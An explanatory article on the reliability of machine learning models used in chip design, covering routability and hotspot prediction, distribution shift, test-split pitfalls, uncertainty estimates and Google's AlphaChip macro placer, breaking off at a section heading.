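# Reliability of machine learning tools used inside engineering and chip design workflows

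## What machine learning does in a chip design team, and how it goes wrong

Engineering companies train machine learning models for their own staff as well as for the products they sell. A chip maker may train one to predict where a layout will break the factory's rules, a car maker to replace a slow airflow simulation, and a software company to choose which tests to run after a code change. An in-house model is one that an organisation trains or adapts itself for its own work. Such a model can give wrong answers even though nobody is attacking it and few people outside the company know it exists. The engineers who rely on it may have no quick way to tell when it is wrong.

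Chip design is a long sequence of steps, and software carries out most of them. A mistake that gets through every step ends up in the silicon, where nobody can change it.

### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle and is usually written in a language called Verilog. They simulate this code with a testbench, a second piece of code that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs. A mistake found at this stage can be fixed by editing the code and simulating it again. Simulation is part of functional verification, the work of showing that a design does what it should. Chip engineers who answered a 2026 survey by Siemens EDA, a supplier of chip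 design software, said verification took 49% of project time on average.

A synthesis program then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Formal equivalence checking can prove mathematically that the netlist gives the same outputs as the RTL for every input, but not that the RTL was correct.

The next stage, place and route, fixes where each circuit element sits and how the wires run. Mistakes do more damage here because the decisions depend on one another. The position of the large blocks constrains the wires between them, and the wires determine whether signals arrive in time. A failure at any stage can also invalidate what the architects assumed at the start, according to *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers. *Use Cases and Deployment of ML in IC Physical Design* (Ghose, Kahng and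 colleagues) reports that engineers may wait days or weeks to learn what a change did.

Signoff is the set of final checks, such as timing, layout rules and power supply, that a design must pass before manufacture. A team that finds an error at signoff either patches the layout or goes back several stages, with the delivery date close. After signoff, the factory makes the masks, the stencils that print each layer of the chip, and processes the wafers. An error first found in the finished chip may force a respin, which means manufacturing a corrected version. The company then loses months of sales and pays for new masks and wafers. Both had been getting more expensive when Siemens EDA reported on its 2022 survey.

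### Predicting, optimising, generating

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check chips. The machine learning models used in this software do one of three jobs.

Some machine learning tools predict what a slower tool would find. A routability model, for example, estimates from a placed layout where the wiring will be too crowded or will break a layout rule, before anyone has run the router. It learns from past layouts, each labeled with the true answer that the slow tool eventually gave. Thomas Andersen, who led machine learning at the EDA company Synopsys, told the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering that every EDA vendor had built such predictors for timing or routing, and that they had succeeded less than some people expected, largely because of the data.

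Others optimise. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, both commercial products, search for good settings of the design tools themselves. Andersen described the underlying method, reinforcement learning, as poking a complex system and learning from its response, and said that in Synopsys's experiments it always beat the human, who cannot carry out a hundred runs in parallel. That is a vendor's account of its own product. An optimiser also needs a score, and since the real outcome takes so long to obtain, the score is often a proxy cost, a cheap number that the optimiser minimises in place of the outcome that matters. The usual one in placement is half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of pins that one wire must join, draw the smallest rectangle around them and add its width to its height; then sum over all groups:

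HPWL = Σ [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)]

The sum takes almost no time to compute and tracks the later results fairly well. But it leaves out congestion, signal timing and power supply quality, as Tschand and colleagues note, so two placements with the same score can have very different results at signoff.

The third job is generation, in which a language model writes RTL from an English description. In a system such as AutoChip, the model also calls a simulator repeatedly to repair its own output. The code may compile without errors and still describe the wrong circuit.

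The kind of error a tool can make depends on its job. Engineers can check a prediction against the true answer by running the slow tool. Generated code either meets the specification or doesn't, though finding out may take many tests or a proof. An optimiser's output usually has no true answer to check against, because nobody knows the best possible placement of a real chip. Engineers can only test whether another method does better.

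It would be unfair to compare these tools with a flawless alternative. Andersen replied to sceptics that conventional EDA algorithms also take shortcuts, and that engineers trust them because developers have tuned them on enough cases. This is reasonable, but it means that the argument for trusting a learned tool depends on whether its training cases resemble the next chip.

### The in-house case

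*The Dark Side* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest treatment of what can go wrong, sorting the concerns into four types. Three involve an attacker, who may try to extract confidential designs from a model, copy the model and so destroy its owner's commercial advantage, or make it fail on chosen inputs. The fourth, called inherent unreliability, involves no attacker. The model's accuracy drops unexpectedly on new samples, which harms whoever uses it.

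Which concerns apply depends on who builds the model and who uses it, and Xie and colleagues set out four arrangements. A vendor may sell predictions from a sealed model, perhaps through a cloud service. The model may be open to inspection, because its developers published it or because somebody broke into it. A vendor may sell only the method, which the customer then trains on its own labelled designs. Or a design company builds and trains the model itself for its own flow, so that provider and user belong to the same firm and work closely together. In this last arrangement attacks matter much less. Inherent unreliability remains, as it does in the other three. (The customer who trains a vendor's method on its own designs also has an in-house model in the sense given above, though one with parts it cannot inspect.)

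At the time, only a small portion of published methods were for in-house use, and Xie and colleagues expected builders and users to separate further, much as chip design, EDA and fabrication had split into different companies. Although they do not dwell on this advantage, an in-house team has both the training designs and the new one, so it can at least compare them, which an outside customer of a sealed model cannot do.

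But comparing them is hard. Xie and colleagues give three reasons why unreliability is worse in chip design than in most uses of machine learning.

First, designs differ enormously, even among processors from a single supplier. A model trained on Arm's small Cortex-M0 in a 40 nm process will not necessarily do well on Arm's Neoverse N2, a server processor, at 5 nm. (A process node such as 40 nm or 5 nm is a generation of manufacturing technology with its own layout rules.) Photographs in a standard image benchmark do not differ in this way. New nodes also keep arriving. Andersen said that this happens every 18 months and that teams pretty much have to start from scratch each time, without knowing which of the old training data is still worth keeping.

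The second reason is that the team can check a prediction only by running the slow tool that the model was meant to let it skip. Checking a small random sample can easily miss the failures. If the model fails badly on five of 100 designs and the team runs the slow tool on five picked at random, there is about a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the bad ones. With ten checks, the chance is still about 58%.

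Finally, the data is complex. A circuit holds orders of magnitude more information than an ordinary image, and the model has to imitate the highly complex software that processes it. This makes it difficult to tell how far a new layout lies from the training data, or how that distance affects accuracy. Engineers want to know whether a model will work at 7 nm, or on a graphics processor, and Xie and colleagues reported that the answer came mostly from the developers' confidence and intuition. They knew of no systematic study of the question, and they called their own experiments with layout predictors preliminary.

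### Escapes, false alarms and shift

Suppose a team divides each layout into 1,000 squares and trains a model to flag those where the finished wiring will break a rule. On a layout much like the training data, 50 squares break a rule. The model flags 60 squares, 45 of them correctly. An escape is a real fault that a model or check fails to flag, so there are five escapes here. The 15 flags on sound squares are false alarms.

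The team then moves to a chip with large memory blocks, which the training data lacked. Again 50 squares in 1,000 go wrong, but the model flags 40 squares, 25 of them correctly, which leaves 25 escapes and, as before, 15 false alarms. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Overall accuracy falls only from 98% to 96%, but the share of real faults that the model misses rises from a tenth to a half.

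The same loss can happen gradually. Each time the company installs a new version of its router or revises its library of standard circuit cells, the true answers for a given layout change a little. Distribution shift that builds up over time is called drift. Ghose and colleagues list stale data among the common problems of machine learning in chip layout, and their checklist for a new project includes whether the team can retrain quickly and cheaply enough to keep up with new tool versions and cell libraries.

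### What a later check will catch

In the example, the team finds all the escapes on the layout it goes on to build, because the router runs next and the layout check at signoff reports every broken rule. By then the team has lost some days. False alarms go undetected. If an engineer believes a false flag, they spread the cells further apart, or discard the layout and try another. The resulting chip is legal but somewhat larger or slower than it had to be. Nobody routes the discarded layout, so nobody learns that the flag was wrong, and the mistake never reaches the data for the next round of training.

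Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that undetected loss of accuracy can lead to a much less optimised design or even to chip failure. The two outcomes need different remedies. Signoff checks will not flag a design that is only less optimised, because it breaks no rule. To detect the problem, the team has to run a competing method on the same design and compare the results. Ghose and colleagues name the lack of strong baselines for such comparisons as a pitfall.

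Andersen's example of outright failure was hold time, the short interval after each clock tick during which a signal must stay steady. A chip that is too slow for its clock can often run on a slower one, but a chip that violates hold time fails at any clock speed. Whether a learned timing model can cause such a failure depends on where it is used in the design process. If engineers use it to choose between early layouts, and conventional timing analysis still covers the entire chip at signoff, a bad prediction wastes effort. If the model replaces that analysis, even for part of the chip, the error can reach the manufactured chip. In their checklist, Ghose and colleagues recommend that a team settle beforehand whether it must find output errors at all, whether a fast verifier exists, and whether to stop or try again after a failed check.

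Conventional checks also have gaps. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail when hardware, firmware and real workloads interact, even if every block is correct, every formal property passes and the software boots on an emulated chip. No later check before manufacture would catch an error in these interactions, whether a person or a model introduced it.

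### How often chips fail from any cause

The best-known measure of those gaps is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version needs no respin before production. Siemens EDA has tracked it since 2007 through Wilson Research Group surveys. The latest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, had 604 qualified participants, 320 working on custom chips (IC/ASIC projects) and 284 on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Of the custom-chip group, 5% reported first-silicon success.

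| Survey | First-silicon success, custom chips | Participants, FPGA projects included | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24% | 980 | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 597 | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 | Sample provider |

SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* and Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* give the participant counts for the two older surveys. The figure was about 30% for some twenty years before 2022.

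The column on recruitment matters because the method changed. Up to 2022 the survey went to people on industry lists, including members of Siemens's own training site. Since 2024 a commercial sample provider has supplied the participants, who must show relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparison between the two periods, so some of the fall from 24% to 14.4% may reflect a change in respondents. The fall from 14.4% to 5% occurred under the same recruitment method, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it. If all 320 participants answered, 5% is 16 people, with a sampling error of two or three percentage points either way. The mix of projects might explain more of the fall, since processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest things to design, are strongly represented in 2026.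 The survey also counts respondents, not chips, and Siemens has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells verification software. These are reasons for caution about the exact 5% figure, but it seems safe to conclude that most projects in this population need more than one attempt.

None of this measures the effect of machine learning. Logic and functional errors remain a major contributor to respins, alongside firmware, power, clocking, timing, safety and security. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) states that the data do not establish any single factor as the cause of the decline. The 2026 edition was the first to ask about AI, so there is no earlier figure for AI use to compare with the respins. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants say they use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, and 9.0% describe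 it as broadly integrated.

The base rate does affect how much a team can rely on downstream checks. Signoff will catch a broken layout rule, but it is a weak general assurance when most first chips pass it and still need a respin. *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, in Semiconductor Engineering, quotes Foster as saying that three-quarters of projects in the 2024 survey were running late, up from a historical two-thirds. A late team has a strong incentive to accept the fast model's answer and skip the slow tool. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster found that the decline in first-silicon success was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that have begun to design their own chips. These newcomers are also likely to have few past designs on which to train their own model.

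## Predicting layout problems on designs unlike the training data

A company new to chip design has few past designs, and its next chip may resemble none of them. Most of the evidence on how well models predict layout problems in that situation comes from routability models, introduced earlier, and hotspot detectors, which pick out small layout patterns that the factory is likely to print badly. Xie and colleagues call these two the most representative and best-studied topics in machine learning for chip design.

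### From a placement to a congestion map

At the end of placement every circuit element, or cell, has a position, but there are no wires yet. The router adds them in two steps. Global routing lays a coarse grid over the chip and decides which grid squares each wire will pass through. Detailed routing then fixes the exact track of every wire. The border between two neighbouring squares has room for only so many wires, and Kim (2026), in *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra*, defines congestion as the excess:

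congestion = max(0, demand − supply)

Demand is the number of wires that have to cross the border, and supply is the number that fit. Engineers have to run the router to find the exact demand. *VeriHGN* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing takes up to 70% of total design time.

A learned predictor skips the router. It starts from a rough estimate of demand called RUDY (rectangular uniform wire density), which takes very little time to compute. RUDY takes the same rectangle as half-perimeter wirelength, drawn around each net (a group of pins that one wire must join), and spreads the wire evenly over it. A rectangle of width w and height h needs roughly w + h of wire over an area of w × h, so

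RUDY of a grid square = Σ (w + h) / (w × h), summed over all nets whose rectangle covers the square

A net 10 units wide and 5 high adds 0.3 to every square under it. A net ten times as wide and ten times as high adds only 0.03 to each square, but covers a hundred times the area.

Holtz and Cheng (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, describe a typical network. It takes three maps as input, like the three colour channels of a photograph. One map holds the RUDY values, another holds a variant that reflects pin density, and the third shows the positions of the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The network outputs one map with a congestion value for every square. Developers get the labels by running a commercial global router on the same placements, then train the network until its maps come close to the router's.

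Predictors of rule violations work in the same way, but their labels come later in the flow. In *Automatic Routability Predictor Development Using Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the input maps come from the finished placement and the labels come from the rule check after detailed routing. Xie and colleagues report that models generally predict violations less accurately than congestion, perhaps because a violation can depend on the exact shape of a pin, which a coarse map blurs.

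### Patterns that print badly

To make each layer of a chip, the factory shines light through a mask onto a coated wafer. The printed shapes never match the drawn ones exactly, and some arrangements tend to print with a gap in a wire or a bridge between two wires. Engineers call these arrangements hotspots. *A Systematic Study of Hotspot Detection in Physical Designs using Machine Learning*, by Verma, Pack and Madhavan of the chip maker GLOBALFOUNDRIES, describes them as complex patterns that are very difficult to manufacture but pass all the design rules, so an ordinary rule check misses them.

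Lithography simulation is the slow way to find these layout problems. It cuts the layout into small windows, called clips, and computes how light passes through the mask and how the coating responds. *Lithography Hotspot Detection and Mitigation in Nanometer VLSI* (2014) says simulation is accurate but takes so much computation that designers could hardly run it inside a loop that repeatedly improves a layout. An older shortcut compares each clip with a library of known bad patterns, so it misses any that aren't in the library.

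A learned detector takes an image of a clip, returns the probability that the clip is a hotspot, and flags the clip if that probability exceeds a threshold. Engineers can lower the threshold to miss fewer hotspots, but this produces more false alarms. The training labels come from simulations of earlier layouts. Xie and colleagues trained their detectors on 34,356 clips.

Routing exposes any problem a routability predictor misses, but a missed lithography hotspot may go unnoticed if later simulation doesn't cover it. Tech Design Forum's *Litho hotspot analysis gets machine-learning turbocharge* describes a detector that Mentor, an EDA company, and Samsung Foundry used on two test chips. The detector cut the area that needed full simulation to between 1% and 5%, and it found 90% of the potential problems on both chips. A team that simulated only the flagged area of a real product would send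 the other 10% to the factory unless another check caught them.

### One hundred hotspots in a million clips

Hotspots are rare, which makes a detector's accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a layout yields one million clips, of which 100 are true hotspots. The detector flags 95% of the true hotspots (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other clips.

| | True hotspots | Sound clips | Total |
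|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

There are five escapes and about 10,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95/10,094, or 0.94%. More than 99 flags in every 100 are wrong, although the detector classifies 99% of all clips correctly. (A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.)

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged clips. If they go to the simulator, the team simulates about 1% of the chip and finds 95 of the 100 hotspots. If a program instead moves wires at every flag, it makes about 10,000 unnecessary changes to correct 95 hotspots. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.01%.

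The choice of test score can hide a predictor's weaknesses. *CircuitNet* (2022), which introduced an open dataset of chip layouts for machine learning, reports two scores for the same predictor of rule violations. The area under the ROC curve, which relates recall to the false alarm rate and ignores how rare violations are, was 0.95 out of 1, while the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.63.

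A recall of 95% is an estimate. If a detector finds 95 hotspots in a test with 100, its true recall could lie anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A team can't easily check the figure on a new chip, because if it simulates a random sample of 10,000 unflagged clips, there is about a 95% chance that the sample contains none of the five escapes. In practice the figure comes from old layouts on which somebody simulated every clip, so its usefulness depends on how closely the new chip resembles them.

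### Why a random split flatters a model

Xie and colleagues built their routability data from 74 designs in several public benchmark collections. They synthesised and placed each design many times with different settings, which gave 7,131 placements, all in one 45 nm cell library. A carefully designed congestion model averaged 0.83 but scored below 0.70 on a few test designs, which an engineer could not have known from the average alone.

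The usual way of testing a model, on a random share of the data, can hide such failures. The 74 designs have an average of about 96 placements each. If a developer shuffles all 7,131 placements and sets aside a fifth for testing, the training set will contain about 77 layouts of the same circuit as each test layout, made with other settings. When Xie and colleagues projected their layouts onto the two directions in which the data varied most, layouts of the same design formed tight clusters. A model can therefore do well on a shuffled test set by filling in gaps within clusters it was trained on. The score estimates the model's accuracy on another placement of a design in the training set, but an engineer starting a new chip needs to know how accurate it is on designs outside that set.

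To estimate how well a model will predict layout problems on unfamiliar designs, the developer has to remove every placement of some designs from the training data and test only on those designs. With few designs, the developer can train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat for each design. *OpeNPDN* (2021), which describes a neural network that designs a chip's power supply wiring, uses this procedure. The developer should also publish the score for each design, since the average can hide a poor score.

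A held-out design may still closely resemble the training designs. In the plot by Xie and colleagues, designs from the same benchmark collection lay close together, while designs with macros lay far from most of those without. The version of CircuitNet that Holtz and Cheng used contains six designs, two versions each of three small processors. Training on one version of a processor and testing on the other does hold out a whole design, but it shows little about how the model would perform on a graphics chip.

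Adding more designs to the training data may not help either. Xie and colleagues sorted their designs by layout size and trained three models to detect rule violations. The 2022 preprint of their paper gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test designs | Trained on middle-sized | Trained on small and middle-sized | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.6 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| Middle-sized | 75.6 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
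| Large | 71.3 | 64.9 | 71.0 |

On middle-sized designs, the model trained on designs of all sizes scores 4.3 points lower than the model trained on middle-sized designs alone. The two are practically equal on large designs, and the model trained on all sizes is slightly ahead on small ones. Adding small designs to a training set of middle-sized ones lowers accuracy on large designs by 6.4 points. The experiment is preliminary, and size is a crude way to sort designs, but the results are evidence against assuming that a company should pool all its designs for training.

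Hotspot researchers found the same problem with random splits. *Metrics for Characterizing Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection Methods* (Wuu, Pikus and Marek-Sadowska, 2011) showed that accuracy measured on a random partition of benchmark samples may not reflect a method's ability to predict, and proposed measuring "memorizing" and "predictive" accuracy separately. *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection* (Reddy, Madkour and Makris, 2019) criticised the public benchmark that the field had shared since 2012 and tested on previously unseen patterns, the hotspot equivalent of holding out a whole design.

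Since then much of the effort has gone into making artificial layouts. *Automatic Layout Generation with Applications in Machine Learning Engine Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that detectors performed satisfactorily on the known public benchmarks, and presents a layout generator built to test them on more complicated patterns. *On Improving Hotspot Detection Through Synthetic Pattern-Based Database Enhancement* (Reddy, Xanthopoulos and Makris, 2020) adds synthetic patterns to the training data, noting that hotspots vary from design to design. The Mentor and Samsung detector also learned from generated layouts, partly so that it would be ready before any real 7 nm designs were available.

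This seems sensible because a factory can simulate as many artificial clips as it has computing time for, but real designs may contain patterns that the generator never produces. *OpeNPDN* illustrates this risk on a different task, where a network trained only on synthetic data was less than 60% accurate on real designs before its developers trained it further on real ones.

### A new design or a new process node

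Some recent work on congestion uses stricter tests. *AiEDA* (2025), which describes an open-source library for machine learning in chip design, divides 30 designs into 19 for training, 3 for tuning and 8 for the final test. The model tended to overestimate congestion on the test designs but preserved the relative pattern of crowded and empty areas. It did notably better on medium and large designs than on small ones. *AiEDA* calls this sufficient for optimisation that takes congestion into account, which is fair if the placement program only uses the predictions to find the worst squares. It would not be sufficient for a team that discards every layout above a fixed limit, because the overestimates would lead the team to discard good layouts without noticing. The test is also easier than it could be, because the training and test designs come from the same three size groups.

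Hu and colleagues trained their model on one process node and tested it on the other, using later CircuitNet data that covers designs at 28 nm and 14 nm. Their main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the cells, from least to most congested, with the true order. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training and test | Trained on the test node | No labels from the test node | 10% of labels | 50% of labels | 90% of labels |
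|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, then 14 nm | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.330 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 14 nm, then 28 nm | 0.548 | 0.258 | 0.353 | 0.516 | 0.544 |

Without labels from the new node, the model kept only 44% of its rank correlation in one direction and 47% in the other. An earlier model, MIHC, kept 33% and 39%. Hu and colleagues conclude that transfer without new labels is not yet good enough for practical use. They call the experiment cross-design generalisation, but they changed the node, and with it the cell library and routing resources.

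The average error makes this failure look milder. At 14 nm, it rises from 0.038 to 0.056 when the model is trained on 28 nm data, while the rank correlation falls by more than half. Most of a chip has almost no congestion, so a model that predicts a low value everywhere has a small average error but can't find the crowded spots. Hu and colleagues chose their model by rank correlation for this reason.

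Further training on the new node recovers most of the loss. With half of the target labels, the model reaches about 95% of the score of a model trained from the start on all of them. Hu and colleagues call this modest supervision, which seems to understate the work involved. The 14 nm dataset has around 2,000 samples, so labeling half could mean routing up to a thousand placements. They also don't compare the retrained model with one trained from scratch on the same half. That model might have done nearly as well, in which case the old node's data would have contributed little.

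Models may generalise poorly partly because of how they represent circuits. *HGRP* (2026) argues that treating a layout as an image weakens or loses information about which cells are connected, which could limit generalisation to circuits with a different structure. Like Hu and colleagues, it instead uses a graph in which cells, nets and grid squares are separate kinds of node. The transfer results suggest that a better graph helps somewhat, but a model that loses more than half of its rank correlation still needs new labels. Kim, who reviewed graph methods across chip design, writes that many academic claims have been hard to reproduce or have failed to generalise across designs and process nodes.

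Kim also warns of stage leakage, in which a model meant to predict before routing receives inputs that exist only after routing. Holding out whole designs would not expose this mistake, because the test designs also contain the leaked information. The model would fail only in real use, when those inputs do not exist yet.

### Small changes that should make no difference

Differences between designs and nodes are large. Holtz and Cheng investigated whether very small changes to a layout could also upset a congestion predictor. They allowed at most 1% or 5% of the cells to move, and no cell could leave its grid square. Global routing works on whole squares, so these moves leave its result unchanged, and the correct prediction stays the same. (The two conditions do not stop cells from overlapping, so a placement program might have to adjust some of the moves.)

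They used CircuitNet data to test a graph network and a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The score below measures how similar the predicted map is to the true one. A perfect match scores 1, and developers in this field consider anything above 0.8 good.

| Change to the layout | Convolutional network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.813 |
| Random moves, 1% of cells | 0.797 | 0.797 |
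| Most harmful moves found, 1% of cells | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| Most harmful moves found, 5% of cells | 0.433 | 0.422 |

A search program used the network's weights to find the cell moves that would increase the network's error most. In another version, the program looked for moves that lowered the predicted congestion. Moving 1% of cells reduced the convolutional network's overall congestion score from 0.010 to 0.0012, so the network predicted almost no congestion even though nothing relevant had changed.

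Random moves did little harm, but a placement program can carry out the same kind of search as an attacker. Liu and colleagues, who designed the convolutional network, worked out how its predicted congestion changes as each cell moves, so that a program could move cells to reduce it. Holtz and Cheng's search also minimised predicted congestion. A placement program that follows the predictor closely might therefore produce a layout that has low predicted congestion but is actually congested. Holtz and Cheng did not test this, and a real placement program also has to keep wires short and cells apart, which limits how far it can exploit the predictor's errors.

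As a remedy, they altered half of the layouts in each training batch with moves from their search. The convolutional network's score under the most harmful 1% of moves rose from 0.453 to 0.701, while its score on unaltered layouts fell only slightly, from 0.804 to 0.797. However, its score under random moves fell from 0.797 to 0.712. The extra training thus made ordinary small changes more damaging, so it is worthwhile only if the predictor will steer an optimiser.

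Following this work, in-house engineers can check a model by shifting a few cells at random within their grid squares and comparing its predictions before and after. Because the true congestion hasn't changed, any large difference reveals an error, and the engineers don't need to run the router to find it.

### When a model should withhold its answer

A team can also try to identify the inputs on which a model is likely to fail and send only those to the slow tool. Xie and colleagues suggest measuring how similar a new sample is to the training data, and rejecting it or raising a warning if the similarity is too low. In its simplest form, a program summarises each layout x as a list of numbers z(x) and finds the distance to the nearest training layout:

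d(x) = min ‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖, over all training layouts xᵢ

The tool withholds its prediction when d(x) exceeds a limit. A team can set the limit by holding out each past design in turn, recording its distance and the model's error, and finding the distance at which errors become unacceptable. The method's reliability depends on the summary z, because two layouts can have the same size and wire density and still differ in the detail that causes violations. Xie and colleagues used a simple summary for their plot, and they expect a better one would capture local patterns and the connections between gates.

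Even layout size, a very crude measure of similarity, has some value. In their experiment with three models, choosing the best model for each size class gives an average of 73.1%, against 71.3% for the model trained on everything. (This flatters the method slightly, because it chooses the models by their test results.)

Another approach is to train several models and see whether they agree. An ensemble of M models, trained from different starting points or on different subsets of the designs, gives a mean prediction and a spread:

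mean(x) = (1/M) Σ fₘ(x)

spread(x)² = (1/M) Σ (fₘ(x) − mean(x))²

The tool gives no answer when the models' predictions differ too much. But the models can still agree on a wrong answer. If none of the training designs contained macros, for example, they may all make the same mistake around a macro.

Yang (2021), in *Bridging Gap Between Layout PSHD via Batch Active Learning*, describes disagreement among models as one way to choose which examples to label. Another is to pick examples with a predicted probability near 0.5. An in-house team can use such scores both to decide which uncertain predictions to check by simulation and to collect training data, since each clip it simulates becomes a new training example.

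Ye, Alawieh and colleagues, in *Litho-GPA*, attach a confidence to each hotspot prediction with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that combines distance and uncertainty in one number. It needs a function k that measures the similarity of two clips. The uncertainty of a prediction for clip x is then

variance(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

Here c lists the similarities between x and each training clip, K holds the similarities among the training clips, σ² is the noise in the labels, and I is the identity matrix. When x resembles none of the training clips, c is close to zero and the variance approaches its maximum, k(x, x).

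None of these scores comes with a promise about how often the model will be wrong. Conformal prediction does offer one. The team keeps back n labelled examples that it did not use in training and computes the model's absolute error on each. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the rule for turning these errors into an interval:

q = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest absolute error

interval = f(x) ± q

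The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.06 and the model predicts congestion of 0.20, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26.

Conformal prediction's 90% coverage guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines examples as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In practice, the new example must look like another draw from the same pool. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the calibration examples come from small processors at 28 nm and the new layout is a graphics chip at 7 nm, its error comes from a different pool and the guarantee no longer holds.

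The assumption can fail even within a single node, because placements of the same design tend to resemble each other. To guarantee coverage on new designs, a team has to treat each past design as one calibration example, for instance by taking the model's average error on it. With n examples, the team can guarantee coverage of at most n/(n + 1). Twenty past designs support about 95% coverage, and 99% coverage requires 99 designs, which few companies have.

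The plain interval also has the same width for every input, so it cannot show which predictions to withhold. The team can instead divide each calibration error by the ensemble's spread for that example and use the interval f(x) ± q × spread(x), which widens where the models disagree. For yes-or-no predictions, *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible labels and accepts the prediction only if the set contains exactly one label.

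Coverage guarantees can also mislead when faults are rare. In the example with a million clips, a detector that labelled every clip as sound would be right 99.99% of the time, so it would meet a 99% coverage guarantee while missing every hotspot. The team therefore has to calibrate on hotspots separately, and with 100 of them it can guarantee at most about 99% coverage.

Published measurements of conformal prediction on circuit layouts are hard to find, and Kim lists calibration and uncertainty among the field's open problems. The nearest evidence comes from predicting the quality of batches of semiconductor materials. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that conformal intervals were a significant improvement on predictions without intervals, but that coverage dropped near the control limits, the values at which a batch counts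 as out of bounds. Intervals can meet their guaranteed average coverage over all batches and still be unreliable near those limits, where staff need them most. A congestion predictor could have the same weakness on layouts that the router can only just complete.

Withholding answers also uses up some of the time the model was meant to save. If a detector withheld its answer on 5% of a million clips, the simulator would have 50,000 more clips to process, about five times as many as the detector flags in the earlier example. On a chip very different from its predecessors, a good rule would withhold nearly every answer, and the team would have to rely on the slow simulator until it had enough new labels to retrain the model.

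## Google's reinforcement learning system for placing chip blocks

AlphaChip, which Google built for its own chips, creates part of a chip's layout by choosing positions for the macros, whereas a routability model only assesses an existing layout. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of the TPU (tensor processing unit), the processor that runs its AI models. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether AlphaChip places macros better than older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) published the most thorough outside test in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, and revised the paper in late 2025 to answer Google's criticisms.

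### One macro at a time

A large chip consists of dozens of modules, which Google calls blocks, and AlphaChip works on one block at a time. A block can contain a few hundred large components, called macros, and millions of small logic gates, called standard cells. Standard cells are so small that a program can treat them as points, which makes them fairly easy to place well. Programs that work well on points do badly on macros, which take up much more room. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers working on a macro layout for months and waiting up to 72 hours for the design tools to evaluate each attempt.

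Google's system, AlphaChip, learns to place macros by trial and error. First, a program groups the cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the module into a grid, typically about 30 squares by 30. AlphaChip then places the macros one at a time, from largest to smallest. For each macro, a neural network takes as input the circuit's connections and the positions chosen so far, and assigns each grid square a probability. The system rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, then picks one of the remaining squares at random, weighted by those probabilities. After the macros are placed, a simpler program places the clusters of cells by treating the wires between them as springs.

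Only at this point does AlphaChip receive a reward:

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The proxy cost is wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density. Wirelength here is normalised half-perimeter wirelength, congestion is the average over the most congested tenth of the grid, and density rises when components crowd together. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. When Cheng and colleagues tested the code that Google later published, they set both to 0.5, partly on advice from Google engineers. In one of their tests, AlphaChip placed a small processor called Ariane with a wirelength of 0.122, congestion of 0.850 and density of 0.804, so the proxy cost was 0.122 + 0.425 + 0.402, or about 0.95.

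After each batch of placements, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. This takes tens of thousands of placements, so the reward should ideally take only a few milliseconds to compute. Mirhoseini and colleagues state that this proxy reward must also correlate with the true result to be effective.

The network can also train on other modules first (pre-training) and then continue training on the new one (fine-tuning). For its main results, Google pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 TPU modules and fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each new module.

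### Google's results

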